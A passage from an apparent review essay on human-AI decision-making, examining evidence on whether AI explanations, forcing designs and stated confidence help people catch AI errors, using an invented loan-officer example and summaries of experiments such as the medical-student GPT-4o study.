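| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, if the loan officer learned the outcome of every case, he might notice that the system is usually wrong when its main reason is the applicant's short time in the job. He could not spot that pattern without the feedback, and it would be harder to spot if the system gave no explanations.

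But the evidence for this is thin. The average for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The pattern held when the researchers added each factor from the original analysis to their model in turn, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. They also counted 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original analysis had 142.

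The baseline also limits what these results show. A result of −0.31 means that people with explained advice did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. It doesn't show that the explanations made them worse, because they might have done just as badly with plain advice. A proper test would randomly assign both explanations and feedback, and see whether explanations help more when people also get feedback. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback in one experiment, but they were testing whether people could tell good advisers from bad ones, not what explanations add.

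### How a small average can hide opposite effects

An average near zero may mean that people ignored the explanations. It may also mean that the explanations helped in some cases and did harm in others. The earlier formula for team accuracy shows how this happens. If an explanation changes the share of right AI decisions that people follow (*R*) and the share of wrong ones that they correct (*V*), then:

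change in team accuracy = *a* × change in *R* + (1 − *a*) × change in *V*

The invented officer follows 90% of the system's right decisions and corrects 30% of its errors, and the system is right 80% of the time. Suppose explanations make the system more convincing, so he now follows 94% of its right decisions but corrects only 14% of its errors. His accuracy changes by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 points and stays at 78%, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect from the explanations.

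But with explanations, he overturns about five of the system's correct decisions per 100 applications instead of eight, and lets through 17 of its errors instead of 14. If the bank employs him to catch those errors, the explanations have made him worse at his job.

### Medical students with right and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found opposite effects like these among 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions. For each patient, students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be right, then did so again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They earned more for putting points on the right drug.

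The researchers randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without an explanation. For example, for a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack, GPT-4o gave one drug a 70% chance and another 30%. The explanation compared his cholesterol and other blood fats with the recommended levels and described what each drug does.

GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. The table shows the average number of points out of 100 that students put on the right drug after seeing GPT-4o's advice.

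| | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| Student right at first | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Student wrong at first | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| **AI wrong** | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Student right at first | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Student wrong at first | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Explanations raised students' scores by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The effects were largest when the student and the AI disagreed. Explanations made students more willing to change their choice of drug, both when their first choice was wrong and the AI corrected it and when their first choice was right.

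Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, the overall effect was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

The students averaged about 71 points with explanations, compared with 68 when they got the same advice without them. But they could have scored about 73 by putting everything on the AI's answer each time. The explanations raised scores by bringing the students closer to copying a fairly accurate AI, but they did not make the students better at noticing when it was wrong.

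For a less accurate AI, the gain would shrink. Gain and loss cancel when *a* × 6.3 = (1 − *a*) × 4.9, which gives:

*a* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44

If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would lower the average score with an AI that was right less than about 44% of the time. This figure is very rough, because the confidence intervals for the gain (4.9 to 7.7 points) and the loss (1.8 to 8.0 points) allow anything from about 20% to 60%. The effects would probably also change with a much worse AI, because students might find its explanations less convincing.

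An AI that passes this point may still not be worth using. On similar questions before the experiment, the students chose the right drug 61.7% of the time without help. If an AI were right half the time, advice with explanations might be better for the students than advice alone, but they might do best with no advice.

By the same calculation, explanations of this kind look better as AI systems become more accurate, because fewer of the decisions they support are wrong. But they still make each remaining error harder to catch, which is a problem for a hospital that keeps doctors in charge to catch those errors.

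Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the first group's performance by 3.1 points and the second group's by 6.6. The researchers conclude that probabilities made the explanations more harmful.

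That conclusion seems too strong. The gap between the two losses is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also had more points to lose. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, they scored 18.2 points, compared with 10.4 for students who saw a single recommendation. With explanations, they still scored higher on wrong advice, at 11.6 points compared with 7.3.

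The experiment used exam questions with one correct answer, and its participants were students, who may be easier to persuade than experienced doctors. The students also rated probabilities instead of treating a patient. The direction of the two effects is still well supported, because the researchers assigned explanations at random and had 3,855 judgements.

### More persuasion, or better checking?

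The students' results fit those of an earlier, widely cited experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). According to the summary in *The Transparency Paradox*, explanations led people to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve decisions.

Explanations can also have opposing effects on whether people follow wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without feature attributions. The study measured how often they gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation. People who found the system more transparent did this less often, other things being equal. But they also tended to think the system was more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those views gave up correct answers more often.

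This could explain why explanations sometimes seem to have no effect even when the AI is wrong. One loan officer may notice from the explanation that the system ignored an applicant's savings, while another is impressed by how thorough the same explanation looks. However, the evidence for the separate paths is weaker than the evidence from the medical students. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but not people's trust or their sense of who was responsible, so other differences between participants may explain part of the pattern.

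An explanation can be wrong even when the AI's decision is right. An officer who finds that the stated reason is false may then reject a correct decision. In a study with 136 participants, *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) found that flawed explanations affected both how much people relied on the AI and how well people and the AI performed together. An experiment that uses only accurate explanations can't measure this effect.

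In some experiments, explanations also clearly improved on plain advice. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared experts using an AI that explained its advice with experts using one that didn't, on real tasks from their own fields. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was one-fifth as high with explanations. That gain could be small or large in practice, because it could mean a fall from 5% to 1% or from 50% to 10%.

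Such gains may occur partly because the explanation lets people check the AI's decision. A factory inspector who sees which part of a product the AI flagged as defective can check that part for a scratch. The medical students could check whether the AI had read the blood tests correctly, but they needed the knowledge that the question tested to judge whether it had recommended the right drug.

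## Why can explanations raise confidence without improving judgement?

The medical students in Wuhan moved towards GPT-4o's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right. An explanation can also make a person more confident in a decision without changing it. If the loan officer has already decided to reject an applicant, reading a sensible paragraph about her debts may make him more confident, even though he already knew about them.

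### Two ways to become more confident

People use their confidence to decide when to look again. Suppose the officer makes 100 decisions with the system's help, 78 of them right, and reopens the file whenever he doubts a decision. In this invented example, explanations could change his doubts in two ways:

| | Right decisions he doubts (of 78) | Wrong decisions he doubts (of 22) | Files he reopens |
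|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| Explanations make him surer of everything | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Explanations make him surer only when he is right | 13 | 13 | 26 |

Suppose someone reopens the files he is unsure about, including 13 that he decided wrongly. If explanations make him surer of every decision, he reopens about half as many files but no longer rechecks seven of those 13. If they make him surer only when he is right, he saves time and still rechecks all 13. His average confidence rises in both cases, so an experiment that reports only the average can't distinguish them. Researchers have to report confidence separately for right and wrong decisions, or test how closely confidence follows accuracy.

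A general rise in confidence isn't always a mistake. If an officer is right 78% of the time but feels only 60% sure on average, becoming more confident would improve his calibration. But it wouldn't help him find the 22 decisions in every 100 that he gets wrong.

### Puzzles with the explanation shown last

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer by showing the answer first and the explanation afterwards. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students first chose the missing panel from eight options and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could change their choice after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, or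 a heatmap of the areas that most affected the output of a network trained on such puzzles.

| | Before the AI's answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. The paper's title comes from this result.

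The rise in confidence was statistically significant but only a fifth of a point, and the explanation may not have caused it. Students always saw the explanation last, after considering the puzzle twice, and no group considered it a third time without one. Some may have felt surer because they had gone over the puzzle again. Confidence did not rise between the first and second looks, which counts against this possibility, but seeing an AI answer that contradicted their own could have kept students from becoming more confident.

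The averages also don't show whether the students became more confident in their right answers, their wrong ones or both. A further analysis covers 206 cases in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of about three answers. So there is no sign that the explanations helped students tell good advice from bad, although a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

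In the same cases, students who were more confident in their first answer were much less likely to switch to the AI's. Those who rated their confidence 1 switched 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who rated it 5. Cohen and colleagues point out that resisting the AI helps only when the AI is wrong. Students whose confidence has little to do with whether they are right will therefore reject good advice as well as bad.

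### Fewer corrections with written explanations?

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students on ten hard puzzles, of which the AI got six right. Students without AI solved 24.6%. Those who saw only the AI's answer solved 53.5%, compared with 55.0% for those who also saw a heatmap and 57.0% for those who also read an explanation. The fifth group saw the probability the AI gave to each option and solved 60.5%, about as many as the AI alone.

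Students shown written explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students shown probabilities followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. Each group faced only 80 wrong answers in total, and the explanation group corrected 13 while the probability group corrected 30. A few students who happened to be good at these puzzles could account for much of that difference.

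In the revised version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues report that the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant, and that explanations, heatmaps and probabilities each failed to improve accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone. They had first claimed that explanations substantially suppressed error recovery and that probabilities did significantly better. That claim relied on a test that compared every condition at once, including students with no AI and a decision rule that the researchers simulated afterwards. Such a test can come out significant even if explanations and probabilities don't differ. The results are a reason to run a larger experiment, but they don't establish that written explanations hide errors.

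It also measured the students' trust in the AI rather than their confidence. Those who saw probabilities gave the highest trust ratings (4.54 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for written explanations), but trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The finding that explanations raise confidence therefore comes only from the 27 students in the first experiment.

### When the explanation did improve judgement

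The third experiment used ten questions from the law school admission test, with 20 students in each of four groups. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by test experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
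| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, the model's explanations helped students follow more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, and the students scored 12.5 points higher than the AI alone. The improvement in correcting wrong answers is less certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the paper prints the same test statistic for both, possibly by mistake. The medical students, by contrast, followed more of the AI's answers whether they were right or wrong.

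The result probably differed partly because the question and the explanation were both text. A reader can compare each step of the argument with the passage and may notice one that doesn't follow. With a puzzle, the reader first has to turn a phrase such as "the shapes rotate from left to right" into a picture, and cognitive fit theory predicts that this kind of conversion will cause trouble.

But the experiments also differed in other ways. Cohen and colleagues mention the quality of the models and their explanations. The probabilities may also have been less useful for the law questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. All the participants were students with a background in science or engineering, so the results may not hold for lawyers or loan officers.

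### When confidence does not rise

Larger experiments give less support to the idea that explanations make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about 200 people rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.78 with no explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. Participants were already fairly confident without an explanation, so their ratings had limited room to rise.

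Participants were only slightly more confident when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong. The gap was 0.16 points without explanations, 0.22 with the explained verdict and 0.04 with the explained uncertainty. These differences are too small to use in deciding which cases to look at again.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations change how closely confidence follows accuracy. They asked 320 people to use a table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also read an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

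People were right more often when they felt surer, especially about incomes. The explanations had no clear effect on this relationship and did not significantly change accuracy, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would weaken the relationship and reduce accuracy.

People followed GPT-4o's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. That would explain why following the prediction more often did not improve accuracy, even though GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time.

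These participants also learned the right answer after every decision. Berger and colleagues' analysis suggested that explanations might help under those conditions, but here they did not, at least within 20 test decisions. In contrast to the staged puzzles, people followed more of the AI's advice while their confidence remained about as informative as before.

### Wrong answers that make people sure

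People can become much more confident without reading any real explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. They told it to answer briefly, so participants saw little argument for its answers.

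The project consisted of five experiments with 3,132 people. One experiment, with 812 participants, measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of them could ask for the AI's answer to each question. Half also had money at stake. They won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Declined to answer |
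|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
| AI available, no money | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| No AI, money | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
| AI available, money | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, people's average confidence without AI closely matched their accuracy. With AI, they were about two and a half times as confident and roughly a third as accurate when no money was at stake. They must have given up some answers they would have got right without it.

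Part of the jump in confidence may come from fewer people saying "I don't know", since those who said it presumably felt unsure. But this can explain only a little of the jump. Even if everyone who said "I don't know" without AI had reported zero confidence, the others would have averaged about 36.

Money changed people's behaviour more than their confidence. With money at stake, they asked for the AI's answer on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 and got more questions right, but their confidence did not fall significantly. In another experiment, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it. When no money was at stake, they declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people with no AI.

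Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. That seems too harsh on the participants, who didn't know it was wrong. Most people would reasonably expect an AI to know what colour the team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The experiment shows how much confidence an answer can create when people can't check it. Nearly all the advice was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether correct advice would have created even more confidence.

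The result also seems to conflict with the staged puzzles, where the AI's answer didn't change students' confidence. Those students had already committed to an answer, and they knew that the AI was right only about 76% of the time. On many of the film questions, people had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

The AI's tone may also matter. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. People who had worked with a very confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it, and feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. If the loan officer's system labels every rejection "clear", he may also feel surer about applicants he assesses alone.

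### Is it the fluent wording?

A common suggestion is that people mistake fluent text for good reasoning. Language models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so a reader who judges by fluency would gain as much confidence in a wrong answer as in a right one.

Marusich and colleagues found that neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in how often people followed the AI's advice, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect. This is not what we would expect if persuasive wording were the main cause. The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which people may have found unconvincing. People also took much longer to respond after reading them. The neutral explanations were fluent too, so the experiment doesn't rule out fluency as a cause. Testing that would require some people to read the same reasons in clumsy prose.

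Another test is to keep the fluent text and remove its connection to the case. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did this with a program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the program's feature attributions into short written explanations. The same two language models, rather than people, then read the explanations, estimated the size of the error in each forecast and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

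| Text shown with the forecast | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly. The matching explanation raised confidence significantly, while the increase from the wrong week's explanation fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. In a similar comparison in the same paper, however, adding an explanation to the attributions and the forecast's past error rates did not raise confidence significantly, so the effect is not very stable.

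They also altered some of the inputs so that the forecasts no longer reflected real consumption, and asked the models which forecasts were unreliable. The models flagged 30% of the altered cases without explanations and 15% with them. False alarms also fell, from 5% of the sound forecasts to under 2%. The explanations seem to have made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable, much as the invented officer became more confident about everything.

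This is only indirect evidence about people, because the number a language model gives when asked for its confidence is not the same as a person's feeling of being sure. The researchers call for tests with human readers. The experiments on placebic explanations with people gave mixed results.

### One good story

An explanation may also persuade because it fits the facts into a story. The loan officer could read that the applicant took on debts, changed jobs and now has little left over each month. Each fact is true, and together they seem to lead to a default, but the story doesn't show whether people like her usually default.

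*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations to take further. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's reasons for it.

People with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. People screened ideas better with AI than alone, whether or not it gave written reasons. The written reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendations alone did. There was also some evidence that the reasons led people to reject unusual ideas with high potential.

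Evaluators followed the AI more when its text was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that people used the text's coherence as a shortcut. This is plausible, but the three conditions did not vary coherence. It may be easier to write a consistent case against a weak proposal, so the evaluators may have been partly responding to the proposal itself.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a later account by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that the written reasons cancelled the benefit of the plain recommendation, and that people who read them rejected more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced. This conflicts with the researchers' own summary, in which both groups with AI did better than people working alone. The researchers' summary deserves more weight. Okoone also puts agreement with the AI at about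 75% both with and without reasons, compared with 54% for people working alone. If these figures are right, the reasons had little effect on overall agreement and mainly affected rejections.

The results describe what evaluators did but not how confident they felt. They fit equally well whether a coherent story made evaluators comfortable with a decision or evaluators saved effort by accepting a reason they could give to others.

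### Fewer alternatives

Once people have one satisfactory account, they may stop looking for others. Johnson-Laird's evidence that people prefer to think about only one possibility gives some reason to expect this. Before the loan officer reads the explanation, he might ask how the applicant could repay. Afterwards he has a complete account of how she would default, and nothing on the screen prompts him to imagine her repaying.

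Marcoccia and colleagues argue that a search engine may turn up sources that disagree, while a language model usually gives a single answer, so its users see no conflict that would make them pause. On this view, users become more confident because they have less to weigh against the decision, even if the explanation is no evidence that the decision is right.

The puzzle experiment supports this idea only weakly. Students who saw probabilities for every option corrected more errors than those who read explanations, but the difference was not significant. On the law questions, explanations did better than probabilities. A proper test would have people list the reasons against their decision, with and without an explanation, and check whether they are more confident when they list fewer reasons. Neither the puzzle experiments nor the film experiments did this, so the idea remains a reasonable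 guess.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can become too confident when an AI agrees with them, even if they reason carefully about its agreement. Suppose a loan officer looks at an applicant's debts and thinks she will probably default. The AI system predicts the same, and he feels surer, as he would if a colleague had reached that conclusion from other information. But if the system also based its prediction on her debts, its agreement gives him very little new evidence.

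Economists call this error "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models it mathematically. In the model, the person and the AI each have some evidence, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the AI's evidence is new to the person, to 1, when none of it is.

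A follow-up paper by the same team, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, gives the correct weights. If default and repayment are equally likely to begin with, and the officer and the AI are equally accurate, then:

combined odds = (officer's odds × AI's odds)^(1/(1 + λ))

Suppose each of them alone would put the odds of default at 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

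| Overlap | Correct combined odds | Correct confidence | Confidence if he ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 9 to 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Half (λ = 0.5) | 4.3 to 1 | 81% | 90% |
| Complete (λ = 1) | 3 to 1 | 75% | 90% |

In every row he rejects the applicant, whether or not he takes the overlap into account. The exponent in the formula moves the odds closer to even but never past even, so when the two are equally accurate, ignoring the overlap makes him too sure but can't change any decision. Of the proposed mechanisms, this one explains most exactly how confidence can rise while judgement stays the same.

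Decisions can suffer when the AI is weaker than the person. If the AI knows only part of what the officer knows, he should ignore it, but he will give its evidence full weight if he neglects the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that an informative AI can then make a person's decisions worse. The damage is small if he trusts the AI's evidence exactly as much as his own. By the follow-up paper's formula, an officer who is right 76% of the time alone would at worst be right about 75% of the time with the AI. That happens when the AI is right about 66% of the time and knows nothing he doesn't. Neglecting the overlap is more likely to make him overconfident than to cause many bad decisions.

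The first paper is purely theoretical and relies on earlier experiments in which people treated related pieces of information as independent. In the follow-up, Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 28.5% of the weight it deserved.

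Such undertrust partly cancels the double counting. If the officer ignores the overlap but gives the AI's odds a weight of 0.285, his combined odds are 3 × 3^0.285, or about 4.1 to 1. This gives him a confidence of 80%, which is almost exactly right if he already had half of the AI's evidence. Making him trust the AI more without making him notice the overlap would then leave him overconfident.

The data could not show clearly whether people neglected the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. The test is whether people give less weight to an AI that shares more of their evidence, and the overlap in this experiment was too small to estimate that precisely. The low weight people gave the AI also seems inconsistent with the film experiments, where people readily followed wrong answers. People may keep their own answer when they have one and take the AI's when they don't.

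An explanation could correct the double counting by showing the officer which evidence the system used. If he reads that the system rejected the applicant for her debts, he can recognise that he has already counted them. But the explanation could also make the double counting worse if reading about the same debts again makes them feel like a second reason. We can't tell from the model which is more likely, because it treats a bare recommendation and a written explanation as the same signal.

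## Which designs help people catch AI errors?

The loan officer decides how carefully to read an explanation. The bank could instead change the screen, or train him, so that he is more likely to notice the system's wrong decisions. Most of these changes take extra time or lead him to override some of the system's right decisions.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think about a case before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name another possible diagnosis before accepting one. In their cost-benefit account, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing as changing how much effort is involved. If people have to do part of the work anyway, they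 save less effort by skipping the check.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think*. People saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

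The researchers tried three forcing designs:

- **Answer first:** people decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- **On request:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Two other designs showed the same suggestion and explanation at once, and some people had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people, most of whom used two designs.

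| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices best, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices best, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On the first choice, forcing raised error recovery from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI chose correctly for 49% of the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which one a bank should choose.

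Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all meals, and the averages suggest why. With the team accuracy formula, 56% overall and 8% error recovery imply that people who saw the advice at once followed about 72% of the AI's right suggestions. With forcing, the figure is about 67%. Forcing therefore gained 19 points on the AI's errors and lost about 5 on its right suggestions, which were three times as common:

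0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 1 point

If both effects stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than 19 / (19 + 5), or about 79%, of the time. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages and the researchers did not test whether forcing led people to follow less of the AI's correct advice. Still, a design that helps people catch many more errors can fail to improve their decisions overall.

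### Did people dislike the designs that helped most?

*To Trust or to Think* is also known for finding a trade-off between how well designs work and how much users like them. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), for example, users in that study gave the lowest ratings to the forcing designs that reduced overreliance most.

On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system often averaged 3.62 with forcing designs and 3.78 when the advice appeared immediately. Trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91, respectively, and neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs more complex, but they did not find the task more difficult.

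The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. The design may not be the cause, since a sceptical person may both give lower ratings and override more advice with any design.

Oddly, only the half of participants with the higher need for cognition, meaning those who most enjoy thinking, clearly disliked forcing. Their rating of how much they wanted to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with forcing, while the other half's did not fall. They may have felt that they were already thinking enough, but their results suggest otherwise. When the AI was wrong, they removed the right ingredient only 8% of the time if they saw its advice at once, compared with 29% with forcing. The other half improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%, but did not get significantly better at making both choices.

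### Later tests of forcing

Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment also favours answering first, which reduced how often people followed flawed advice, especially with a timer.

Another design shows only part of the solution, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which appears to summarize the same experiments, adds that partial explanations worked better than no explanation but less well than the complete solution. If so, there is little reason to withhold part of a solution that people can check.

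Forcing also failed in a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, which had 373 participants and concerned the risk that psychiatric patients will become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This may be because extra thought helps only if it can expose the error. Someone who looks longer at a plate may notice the rice that the AI missed, but a patient's file may contain nothing that settles whether he will become violent.

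### The diabetes study

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. Participants answered each of 20 questions first alone, then after seeing an AI's recommendation, and then with one of six aids. Eighteen people used each aid.

Everyone answered alone first, which is a mild kind of forcing, but the paper's counts show that it gave them little protection. When people had chosen the right meal and the AI wrongly recommended the other, they ended up with the wrong meal 94 times out of 203, or 46%. When they had chosen the wrong meal and the AI recommended the right one, they switched 200 times out of 481, or 42%. They were no better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time.

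The results for the six aids are harder to use, because the paper contradicts itself:

| Aid | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | More accurate | No significant change |
| Labelled picture of the food | No accuracy result | More accurate (p = 0.018) |
| The AI's confidence and an estimate of the user's | More accurate | More accurate (p = 0.004) |
| User enters own confidence and guesses the AI's | Possibly less accurate | No significant change |
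| Questions to think about | Possibly less accurate | No significant change |
| Chart of past performance | More accurate | Borderline (p = 0.092) |

According to the discussion section, the labelled pictures did not help, which adds to the confusion. In the ratings of ease and trust, the scores for the questions and the chart are swapped between the text and the tables, so it is unclear whether people disliked the questions or the chart. The paper consistently reports that stated confidence improved accuracy, and that people found entering their own confidence less pleasant than reading a written explanation.

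Even the result for stated confidence needs caution. Chen and colleagues compared people's third answers with their earlier ones, so part of the gain could come from reconsidering the question. The screen also showed a language model's estimate of how likely the user was to be right, and the prompt for that estimate, as printed in the paper, gives the model the correct answer to the current question. A low estimate could therefore have worked as a hint. With 18 people per aid, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so the aids that seemed to do nothing may have helped a little.

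### Stated confidence

Confidence scores are meant to help people choose which decisions to check. Suppose the bank's system is wrong about 20 of 100 applicants. It gives 50 of its decisions a confidence score of 96%, and two of those are wrong. It gives the other 50 a score of 64%, and 18 of those are wrong. If an officer has time to check 50 files and picks the ones with the lower score, they will include 18 of the 20 errors, compared with about ten if he picks at random.

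Confidence scores mislead a loan officer when the system gives high scores to wrong predictions. A system that counts only last month's pay may wrongly predict, with 96% confidence, that a seasonal worker can't afford a loan, because nothing in its data suggests otherwise. If all 20 errors are of this kind, an officer who checks only the half of the predictions with the lowest scores will find none of them.

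Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell people how confident the AI is. In the meal experiment, stating the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not help significantly more than the plain explanation. Berger and colleagues note that stated confidence did not explain when people and AI did better together in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The medical students in Wuhan did somewhat better when the AI's advice was wrong if they saw two options with probabilities. Probabilities helped Cohen and colleagues' students little on law questions, where the model often gave a wrong answer a high probability.

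Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications and always saw the AI's confidence. Among cases where the AI was right, the odds that a person decided correctly were 2.8 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. For people who saw a general explanation of the AI, the study's statistical model implies that about 73% of these decisions were correct at high confidence and 49% at low confidence. People may therefore reject a lot of good advice because the AI's confidence is low.

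The confidence score may not explain the whole gap, though. An AI is usually most confident about clear cases, which people would also find easier on their own. To separate the effect of the score from the effect of the case's difficulty, researchers would have to show people different scores for the same application.

Cau and Spano also looked at errors the AI made with low confidence. A feature attribution seemed to make people with a low need for cognition copy these errors less often (11% instead of 28%) and people with a high need for cognition copy them more often (24% instead of 17%). But this result comes from only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041). It also excludes errors the AI made with high confidence, which matter most for this design.

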